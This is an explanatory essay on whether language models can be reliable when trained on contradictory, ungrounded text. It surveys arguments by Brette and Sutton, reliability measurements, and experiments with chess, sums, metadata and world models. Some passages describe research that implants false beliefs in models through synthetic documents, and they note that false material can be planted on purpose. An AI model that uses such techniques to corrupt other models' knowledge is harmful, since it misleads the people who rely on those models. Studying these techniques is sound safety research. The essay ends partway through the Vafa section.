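# Can current AI systems reliably solve hard real-world problems? The argument from flawed training data, tested on cases

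## The argument from unreliable and ungrounded training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, its corpus, and uses them to produce new text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models, and people use the assistants to write software, look up facts, ask about symptoms and do office work. People disagree about how far they can depend on the results. The corpus is full of contradictions and errors, and nobody checked most of it against the world, so some critics argue that a program that learns from it cannot gain dependable knowledge of the world.

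The criticism has two versions, which reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Romain Brette, a French theoretical neuroscientist, argues from the contradictions in the training text. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that text gives a learner no contact with events. Judging either version requires a rough idea of how developers make these systems, because the training text is only one of the things that shape them.

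### How developers build a current system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it by removing duplicates, harmful content and some private or copyrighted material. None of the filters the report lists tests whether a sentence is true.

The next stage is pretraining, in which software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The model is a network of numerical connection strengths, called weights. When the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly. This process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds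 of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful.

Post-training changes that. Developers train the base model further on selected examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and a reward or penalty adjusts its weights. The reward can come from human ratings, which are another kind of human opinion. On checkable tasks, it comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker for proofs or a test suite for programs. That check does not depend on what people wrote on the internet.

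Finally, developers put the model inside a harness, software that gives it files, web access and the ability to act. Through the harness, the model can use search, code or a calculator while it works, which is called tool use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more data. Brette and Sutton both mainly criticize pretraining, which is now a smaller part of how AI systems are built than it was.

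### What "reliable", "hard" and "grounded" mean

Reliability requires more than accuracy. A system is reliable on a type of task if it succeeds every time, keeps succeeding when someone rewords the request or changes small conditions, and warns when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering and applies it to AI agents, systems that act through software as well as answer questions.

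Two agents with the same average can differ widely in use. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success at every attempt on every task. Its single-attempt rate is 90%, but its all-attempts rate over five tries, the share of tasks on which all five succeed, is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Another agent always solves the same 90 tasks in 100 and always fails the other ten. Both its rates are 90%, and its user can learn which ten to keep away from it. Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference in a consistency score: they take the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. The erratic agent scores 0.64 in the long run and the steady one scores 1. (So does an agent that fails at everything, which is why nobody should read the score without the accuracy beside it.)

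A hard real-world problem is one that would challenge a competent person and that comes with the messiness of ordinary life, such as unfamiliar software and incomplete requests. Many such problems also can't be checked automatically. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from records of their use, points out that when an agent files a proposal in a shared workspace, no automatic mechanism can establish whether the proposal met the true objective. Mathematics and much of programming are also hard, but their results can be checked automatically.

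Grounded data are records of the world or of how things turned out, such as a thermometer's log, a patient's survival, or the final score of a game. Ungrounded data are what people have said about such things. The training corpus mixes the two, and even a single journal article can contain both measurements and opinions about them. Sutton has a stricter standard, summarized in his lecture slides as "To know is to predict experience". On that view, the learner has to make the prediction itself and then see what happens. A table of last year's temperatures therefore isn't experience in Sutton's sense, although it is grounded data in the ordinary sense.

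### Brette: the corpus contradicts itself

The idea that a model knows whatever its corpus contains is, for Brette (2025), in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, a mistake about what knowledge is. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. Pretraining produces a statistical model of a corpus.
2. The corpus contains statements along with their contradictions, for example that the Earth is round and that the Earth is flat.
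3. Choosing better sources does not remove the contradictions, because science itself consists of rival theories and unsettled disputes.
4. A statistical model of contradictory text reproduces the contradictions. Which side comes out depends on the prompt, and it comes out with confidence.
5. A larger corpus or a larger model changes none of this.
6. Therefore language models will go on giving confident and inconsistent answers, however far developers scale them.

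Premise 3 addresses the obvious suggestion of training on textbooks and leaving out conspiracy theories. That suggestion assumes that science accumulates certified truths, and Brette replies by citing Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and W. V. Quine, who argued against that view in different ways. Theories replace earlier theories that they contradict, and several coexist at any moment. In premise 4, he points out that merging two conflicting confident statements produces a confident contradiction rather than doubt.

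He calls the result "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The usual word, "hallucination", suggests an occasional malfunction. But *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), from Wabash College's student newspaper, The Bachelor, explains that a language model makes everything up in the same way, and that most of what it makes up happens to be true.

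A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, makes a weaker version of Brette's argument. *The limit of language models*, the post under discussion, defends the idea that text prediction, carried far enough, leads to general intelligence. The commenter objects that the input is "a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions", and that learning to imitate them may produce a model of the nonsense on the internet instead of a model of the world, a result Brette says is inevitable.

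When training texts disagree, pretraining teaches a model how often each answer appears in each context. Suppose that in some context a share *q* of the texts continue with "round" and the rest with "flat", and that the model gives "round" the probability *p*. Its average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Brette is therefore right that nothing in pretraining favours the true answer. After a prompt in the style of a flat-Earth forum, *q* is low and the best prediction is "flat".

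But the same calculation weakens premise 4. The conflicting claims appear in different contexts, and a model that tracks which sources make which claims can represent both without contradicting itself. A 60 to 40 split inside the model also represents uncertainty, even if each answer drawn from it sounds certain. Whether the user benefits depends on post-training, which can push the model towards answering as the better sources do and expressing that uncertainty. Premise 3 also proves less than Brette needs, because at most it predicts inconsistency where experts are divided. Fields are full of paradoxes at their edges, but astronomy textbooks agree on which planet of the solar system is the largest.

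In a companion post, *No, chatbots are not scientists*, Brette makes exceptions that bring his position closer to common practice. He accepts code from a chatbot when the user can easily tell whether it is correct, and literature searches when the reader can look up the papers. But he denies that the output is guaranteed to be correct unless someone checks it. This position is much more defensible than the claim that language models will always bullshit, and it leaves open how much of the checking could be automated.

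### Sutton: the corpus records what people say

Sutton's version would stand even if every sentence in the corpus were true. He gave it in conversation with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Its steps are:

1. To know the world is to be able to predict what will happen, above all what will follow from one's own actions.
2. A learner gains this ability by predicting, seeing the outcome and correcting itself.
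3. A text corpus records what people said or did, so a model trained on it learns to predict what a person would say.
4. In that training no event in the world shows the model whether a statement was right, and once the model is in use, events that go against it do not change it.
5. Therefore the model has no ground truth to learn from, and more human text will not supply any.

An older thought experiment, about an octopus that learns language by tapping an undersea cable, raises a similar worry about meaning. Sutton is concerned with feedback. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test its beliefs, including what people told it beforehand. Sutton thinks language models have no such definition of "right." He also doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next.

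Patel objected that next-token prediction already is predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model ought to say, not how the world responds. Most of the disagreement comes from this distinction. Suppose an engineer writes in a document that a bridge will hold. Pretraining compares the model's guesses with the engineer's next words. If the bridge falls down, the model can learn of it only from someone else's text, and the training procedure connects that text to the earlier forecast only if doing so helps predict words.

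Sutton makes two further points in the interview that matter for practical work. The first is his big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for anyone to put it into a system in advance, so whoever starts a job has to learn the client's habits and the firm's practices while doing it. Even a perfect corpus would not remove this difficulty. The second point concerns generalisation, which means applying what a system has learned to new cases. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the training problems. If several solutions fit, Sutton argues, nothing in the algorithm makes it select the one that will also work on other problems.

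When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said mathematics was different. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is similar to planning, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned". This exception is consistent with his premises, and it means that success in mathematics doesn't refute his argument.

### Replies: reports of reality, and a start for learning

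Defenders of pretraining answer that the corpus, though a poor record of the world, is very large, and that the most efficient way to predict it is to work out what produced it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. *Quick thoughts on language models* uses gravity as an example. People write about objects falling when dropped, about dropping things on the Moon and on the International Space Station, and about Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. The best way to predict all of this text would be to learn how gravity works.

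The LessWrong poster made a similar point in reply to the commenter. Much text, such as log files, research papers and industry reports, simply reports on reality. It usually differs from fiction and opinion in layout, titles and style, so a model can distinguish between them. The context-dependence that Brette complains of is useful here. If a model can distinguish a flat-Earth forum from a geodesy manual, post-training can favor answers that resemble the manual.

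*The limit of language models* concedes, though, that much of what people know was never written down, and that the corpus may be consistent with several possible worlds, including ours. A perfect predictor would learn the structure of the world, but we can infer little from this about how close an actual network comes. Another commenter asks what process would make a language model a better map of the world and not just of its training text, and calls present models "a very good solution to the wrong problem". The gravity example works because thousands of independent writers describe the same regular behaviour and make different mistakes. When many writers share a mistake, a model predicts their text better by learning the mistake.

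After a week or so of thought, Patel published a fuller answer, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). It argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, since next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model makes a conjecture and is rewarded according to how well it did. Patel grants that the reward is for guessing what a human wrote and is not ground truth. But he cares about whether a model of human text helps a system start learning from ground truth, and he thinks it obviously does. A network with random weights would never produce an Olympiad proof by chance, so it would never get a reward to learn from, whereas a pretrained network gets some problems right, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

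He draws a comparison with two Go programs. AlphaGo started from records of human games, while AlphaZero started from only the rules. AlphaZero was stronger, but AlphaGo was already superhuman, so human data can be a sufficient foundation without being the best one. However, Go and Olympiad problems both have scores. The comparison leaves open what happens in work without a score, which is the area Sutton calls empirical.

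Some recent training methods show a model what its actions led to. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent learning to book flights on the web starts from expert demonstrations, tries its own actions at each step, and trains on the results, such as a changed page or an error message, without needing a reward. This contradicts premise 4 of Sutton's argument as a claim about all training, though the web page shows only the immediate result of a click, not whether the traveller got a sensible itinerary.

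Patel concedes several of Sutton's points. Models in use don't keep learning as animals do, they need enormous amounts of data for what they learn, and the supply of human text is finite. Reinforcement learning on outcomes also extracts very little information, since a task may run to tens of thousands of tokens and the only signal is roughly whether the model succeeded. He doubts only that arguments from first principles can settle how far the present method will go. That seems right, since both arguments are strongest when applied to a model fresh from pretraining, and hardly anyone now uses such a model without the later stages of training.

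### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss these arguments often combine three claims: current systems are unreliable, training data is the cause, and more scale cannot fix the problem. Each could be true without the next. A system might be unreliable for reasons unrelated to its training data, and post-training might fix a fault that did come from the data.

Rabanser and colleagues have some of the most direct measurements of current AI reliability. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The models' stated confidence came to match their actual success rates more closely,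 but on the assistant tasks they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. The study covers two sets of tasks, with a single harness for each, so it supports conclusions only about agents of that kind.

The same experiment gives mixed evidence about the cause. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered many models' scores, as Brette would expect. But results also varied between runs with identical wording, even after the experimenters had switched off random word choice wherever providers allow it (for reasoning models they don't). The remaining variation comes from factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load. These can cause variation without any contradictory text, although rounding can change a choice only when the model's options are almost equally probable, and a contradictory corpus might be one reason they are. A mathematical proof also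 shows that some false answers arise even from clean data. So a system's errors alone don't show that its corpus is the cause.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and less prone to break rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because a large model has more ways to do a task. If that holds up, enlarging a model improves only some parts of reliability. Brette writes that scaling *alone* cannot solve the problem. One can accept that and still expect checkable tasks, search or grounded data to help, so a critic who expects them to fail needs a further argument.

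Trials of office agents and medical advice mainly test whether current systems are unreliable. Three sets of cases test whether the training data is the cause: small models trained on flawed chess games and sums, models of orbits and taxi routes, and models that produce false birthdays after training on true data. The small models also bear on whether scale filters out errors. News search, checkable work in mathematics and software, and driverless taxis show what happens when developers add something other than more text.

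## Small models trained on flawed data: chess games and contradictory sums

Brette argues that contradictory text yields only contradictions. Nobody can test this cleanly on a commercial model, because nobody knows which errors its training data contains or how often each one occurs. Researchers have therefore trained much smaller models on data whose flaws they selected or wrote themselves. They could then check whether a model did better than the people, or simulated people, whose output it copied.

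### Chess models that outplay their sources

Chess suits this purpose because players have ratings. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used about a billion human games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. It trained several models with 50 million parameters (adjustable weights) each, far fewer than a commercial model has. Each model saw only games by players rated at or below a cap, which was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third.

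Each model received games as strings of characters in chess notation and learned to predict the next character. It never saw a board or received the rules, and its training did not reward good moves. The experimenters had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model that could not produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model earns a higher average reward than the best single player in its data:

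R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*, f̂ is the trained model, and R is the average reward (say, the chance of winning) over a set of test positions. With unlimited data, training makes the model match the average of its *k* players:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

This mixture's reward is the average of the players' rewards, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. So if all the players face the same positions, a model that copies the mixture faithfully cannot beat the best player. This is close to a mathematical version of Brette's claim.

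But software can adjust a model's probabilities before drawing the next token, using a setting called temperature, τ. It usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely one. Since the model's probabilities reflect how many players would choose each move, picking the most likely move amounts to a majority vote among the players (strictly a plurality vote, because the winning move needs only more votes than any other).

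At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not play above the level of its training data.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues compared the moves the 1000 model made at the low temperature in 100 games with moves it might have made at τ = 1. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it could exceed five percentage points. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

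The 1500 model's failure has a related but less certain explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, and found the most variety in the weakest group's games and the least in the strongest group's. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Players at 1500 largely share the same gaps in knowledge, so a vote among them can't fill those gaps. This explanation rests on only three models, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. Zhang and colleagues also say they have no evidence that voting produces solutions no human expert could devise.

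### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a chess position has one right move and three wrong ones. Of 100 players, 40 choose the right move and 20 choose each of the wrong ones. A model that copies this mix is right 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it chooses the right move with probability 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 57%. At 0.25 the probability is 84%, and near zero the model is right almost every time, although most of the players chose a wrong move.

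Now suppose that 45 of those 60 players choose the same wrong move, and the remaining 15 are split between the other two. A model that copies this mix still plays the right move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature first raises that figure to 43%, because the rare blunders disappear. It then drops to 38% at a temperature of 0.25 and approaches zero as the temperature falls further. At the setting that made the first model perfect, this model always plays the most common move, which is now wrong. Its user would get no warning, because its answers are perfectly consistent.

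Voting works on written facts too. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about invented people and places, so no model could have known them beforehand. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. A small language model trained on paragraphs by these writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed near that of the individual writers.

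The writers were wrong four times out of five, but their errors varied, so the correct answer was still the most common. This contradicts Brette's premise that a larger corpus changes nothing, provided that the added text comes from sources with independent errors. Adding more such writers makes the correct answer stand out more clearly, but adding writers who repeat the same error does not, and Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions.

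### Random errors and consistent false rules

In the chess and fact experiments, the improvement happens after training, when the software picks an answer. In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tried to measure whether training itself moves probability towards correct answers when right and wrong ones are equally common.

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another the errors were coherent, because the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, like a pupil who always adds the denominators when adding fractions.

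Most earlier research on contradictory data tested whether a model gives the correct answer more probability than one wrong answer. This test favours the correct answer for a reason unrelated to truth, because the wrong answers split their probability among themselves. The same splitting makes a vote work in chess. Suppose the error on a problem could take 12 forms, the average in Krestnikov's main corpus. A model that has learned only how often right and wrong solutions occur gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the 12 wrong ones, about 0.04 each. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model puts half of its probability on wrong answers.

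Krestnikov's measure counts all the wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum includes every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error can take.

With random errors, models of 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, or 59.4% when trained on a differently built corpus. Training therefore favoured correct answers, but only by about nine points over the 50% baseline. The same models scored 87.4% on the pair test, which is 37 points above chance and overstates the effect about fourfold. Smaller models, of 3.5 to 26 million parameters, showed no preference for correct answers on the main corpus, though they scored between 72% and 89% on the pair test. Their shares fell below 50%, partly because very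 small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training, which could mask a small preference.

With a consistent false rule, the correct answer's share was 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. For problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, so the models did not favour the correct answer at any size. When the false rule is consistent, models favour the more common answer. Krestnikov made the false system more common, and the models ranked its answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20. The models also failed to filter out consistent falsehoods in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as "Japan" in place of every "France".

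When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next character, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent false rule. This comparison includes the benefit of splitting, so it measures what a user would get but doesn't isolate a preference for truth.

Krestnikov then tested whether predictability is the decisive property. He kept the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and changed only how he chose among them when building the corpus. In the most learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset from a table of ten he added to the correct result to get the wrong answer. The results below are for models with 474 million parameters and include a single false rule and an error-free corpus for comparison.

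| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which the model never learns | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

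The correct answer lost more of its advantage when the pattern was easier to learn. Even when its share fell below 50%, it still had 65.1% of the probability against the chosen wrong answer alone, so the models had not necessarily adopted the false system. The low share might also come from weaker confidence in the arithmetic generally, and the data that Krestnikov saved can't distinguish the two explanations. A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution is an unexplained exception to the main result. It lost ground to the correct answer even though it was consistent.

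These experiments give limited support to the idea that scale filters out errors. Models preferred correct answers to random errors only once they were large enough, and the preference then stopped growing. They preferred the correct answer in 56.8% of cases at 418 million parameters and 56.6% at 3.08 billion, with slightly lower values between. The largest models weren't trained for correspondingly longer, so this comparison may understate the effect of scale. When the errors followed a single false rule, the share stayed within a point of 50% throughout that range.

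Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer truth because a true system is easier to compress than a false one, and the paper's title still reflects that idea. His control experiments contradicted this argument. For instance, going from one false rule to two raised the pair score from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at 48%. The remaining result is narrower and easier to believe, because it holds on a measure that eliminated most of the effect he first reported.

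Brette doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error, and his example is a coherent one. Flat-Earth theory has standard arguments that its supporters repeat, so Krestnikov's results are no reason to expect training alone to filter it out. The theory is at a disadvantage because many more people write that the Earth is round, and because flat-Earth writers mostly publish in places of their own. A model could use that separation if it learned to treat sources differently.

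### Learning which sources to trust

In the simplest case, a model can favour good sources without judging them. Lawyers write more about law than plumbers do, so a model that copies whoever writes about a subject will mostly copy people who know it. Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two sources, *a* and *b*. Let r be how good a source's answers to a question are and g the probability that text on that question comes from that source. The model can outperform both sources only if the average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) over the test questions is positive, meaning that the better source on a question tends to write more of the text about it. In simulations where each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model trained on enough writers got nearly every answer right. Accuracy improved as the writers kept more closely to what they knew.

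The condition is plausible for contract law or cryptography. It is less plausible for subjects where believers in a false theory write far more than anyone else does. Most astronomers, for example, have little reason to write about whether the Earth is flat.

A model might also learn from experience that one source is more reliable than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and wrote definitions linking each alias to the real name, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". They began each definition with one of two tags, both random strings of characters.

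In the first stage, the model trained on these definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers (if the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), while definitions with the other tag always disagreed with them. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. The experimenters then asked the model about the new aliases.

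The model more often answered as if the definitions with the dependable tag were true. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model had carried over a difference in how it learned from the two tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant". It grew with model size and first became noticeable at one billion parameters, which supports the case for scale in a way the contradictory sums don't. In a variant where the tags were usually but not always right, the tag could outweigh the evidence, and the model absorbed false definitions from the dependable source more readily than true ones from the undependable source. People do this too, and it means that an error in a reputable source may do more damage than the same error elsewhere.

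One result makes "trust" a doubtful description of what the model learned. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the dependable tag. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the bad source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, however, the model did better with the dependable tag than with the new one. They also note that all their datasets are toy datasets.

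Experiments with ordinary web text have since shown that information about sources helps in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text, then drops the addresses at the end of training so that the model can work without them. Models trained this way learned faster. Tests with scrambled codes in place of the addresses showed that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents by source. A scrambled code gives no information about a source's reputation, so the model has to learn what the source is like from its documents.

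According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model's average score on nine tests after 100 billion. Labels for topic or educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained, though combining them with URLs brought no additional gain. In experiments on artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that a model trained on labelled text was worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text it was dealing with. These papers measured how fast models learned or how well they recovered hidden structure, so they don't show that a model trained with labels learns fewer falsehoods.

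Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that when they further trained models on documents that made a claim and flagged it as false, the models came to answer as if the claim were true. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, which are far larger than the chess models. Labelling the claims as fiction did not prevent it either. They suggest that training can reach a solution that includes the negation, but this solution is unstable and further training destroys it.

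The Ars Technica article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports on models trained on documents that described the singer Ed Sheeran as an Olympic sprinter but warned that this was false. When asked about a race against him, the models still answered that he would win "by a massive margin". Repeating the warnings didn't solve the problem, and neither did attributing the documents to a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as naming the runner who had actually won, reduced the average rate of belief across six claims to 39.9%.

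Some kinds of attribution may work better. gabeorosan's shortform on LessWrong reports informal experiments in which flat denials had little effect, but naming a known fiction author or having a credible expert deny the claim lowered belief significantly. These preliminary results from one user deserve little weight, and they fit poorly with the failure of the conspiracy-website label. They would make sense if a cue works only when the model has already learned what usually follows from it, as it had with the tags in Krasheninnikov's first stage.

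A model can very likely tell a flat-Earth forum from a geodesy manual, as defenders of pretraining argue, but these results show that it can still learn a claim as true when the training data clearly indicates that the claim is false. The evidence that models can discount bad sources is much weaker than the evidence that they can recognise them.

### Junk text

Much of the internet is trivial without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how such material affects a model. They continued pretraining four existing models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter/X. One experiment used short, very popular posts as junk and long posts that nobody had liked or shared as the comparison. In another, a language model sorted posts by content, counting sensational claims and clickbait as junk. Human annotators agreed with its sorting 76%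 of the time.

An 8-billion-parameter model originally scored 77.2% on a test of school science questions. It scored 72.1% after training on unpopular posts and 57.2% after training on the same amount of text from popular ones. An even mix of the two gave 69.3%, so the damage depended on the share of popular posts. Sensational posts did less harm, and mixing in 20% of better posts was enough to undo it.

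Xing and colleagues tried to repair the damage by giving the model that had trained on popular posts 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Its science score remained 17.3 points below the original. This is evidence against the assumption that later training can correct whatever pretraining got wrong, at least in the amounts they tried.

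But almost all the model's failures involved skipped reasoning and had little to do with false information. The model answered without working through the question, or left out steps it had planned. Training on short posts teaches a model to give short answers. When a stronger model criticised the damaged model's answers over several rounds, the skipping fell back to about its original level, but the damaged model's criticism of its own answers made things worse. The experiment therefore supports the general worry that poor training text is harmful, but not Brette's account of why. Its conditions are also more extreme than those of ordinary training, because no developer finishes pretraining on tweets alone. The paper limits its conclusions to that platform and those models.

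### From toy models to large ones

A chess position or a sum has a known right answer, and Krestnikov could list all the wrong ones in his corpora, which isn't possible with ordinary language. When he tried his measure on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced, each paragraph had about 2,800 possible wrong versions, and even a model trained only on correct text assigned just 5.6% of the probability to the right version. So nobody can yet use this measure to tell how strongly a commercial model favours true statements over scattered false ones.

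The mix of errors in real training data is also different. Krestnikov's corpora are half wrong, which is much worse than what people write about most well-known facts, though for a popular myth the wrong version may be more common than the right one. Averaging out errors also requires many documents, so it can't help with a question that only one or two address. Models give false answers to such questions even when the documents are correct. And while the errors in the sums are random, people on the internet copy each other, so one person's mistake can spread to many documents. Someone can also cause this deliberately by planting false material.

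Large models, unlike the small ones, have a great deal of other knowledge that a falsehood has to fit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much this knowledge protects a model, using Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model further on the mixture.

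The models absorbed plausible falsehoods deeply. After training on the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), a model could use the wrong figure in related tasks where nobody had mentioned it. For most types of claim, the model held to the falsehood even when instructions told it that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against it over several turns. Variety in the training documents was one of the main reasons the method worked. This weakens the case for relying on diverse sources to filter out errors, because these documents were diverse but all contained the same mistake.

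Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that included the law, it identified the law as false.

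## Predicting orbits and taxi routes without learning the rule behind them

Sutton's objection would apply even if the training text had no errors or contradictions. Two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, use a story about an octopus to make the best-known argument that even accurate text is not enough on its own.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

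The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it never learned which objects the words refer to.

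The story illustrates the difference between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to convey. A learner whose data contain only the expressions can't recover what they convey, no matter how much text it has. Bender and Koller apply this only to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that connect words to something else, such as photographs, or unit tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs.

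The argument predicts fluent answers wherever plausible text is enough, and failure where a task depends on the world outside the text. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered the plea for help against the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice, but the bear is no longer a good test. These assistants have been through post-training, and their training data includes a lot of writing about bears, whereas the octopus heard only two people chatting.

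A cleaner test needs a small world whose rules the experimenter knows exactly. It could also test the obvious remedy of training on records of what happened instead of on what people say. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, has run two such experiments with different colleagues.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides from city records. They computed routes between these points on a street map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models learned to predict the next direction without being given the map.

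One model trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. All the routes were possible on the actual streets, so the data contained no contradictions or opinions.

The models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of origin and destination that had not appeared in training. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. In checks of single steps, the model's top-ranked next turn was almost always legal.

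Legal next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rule, though. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards, because a column is rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. By this theorem, for any two different states of a system, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

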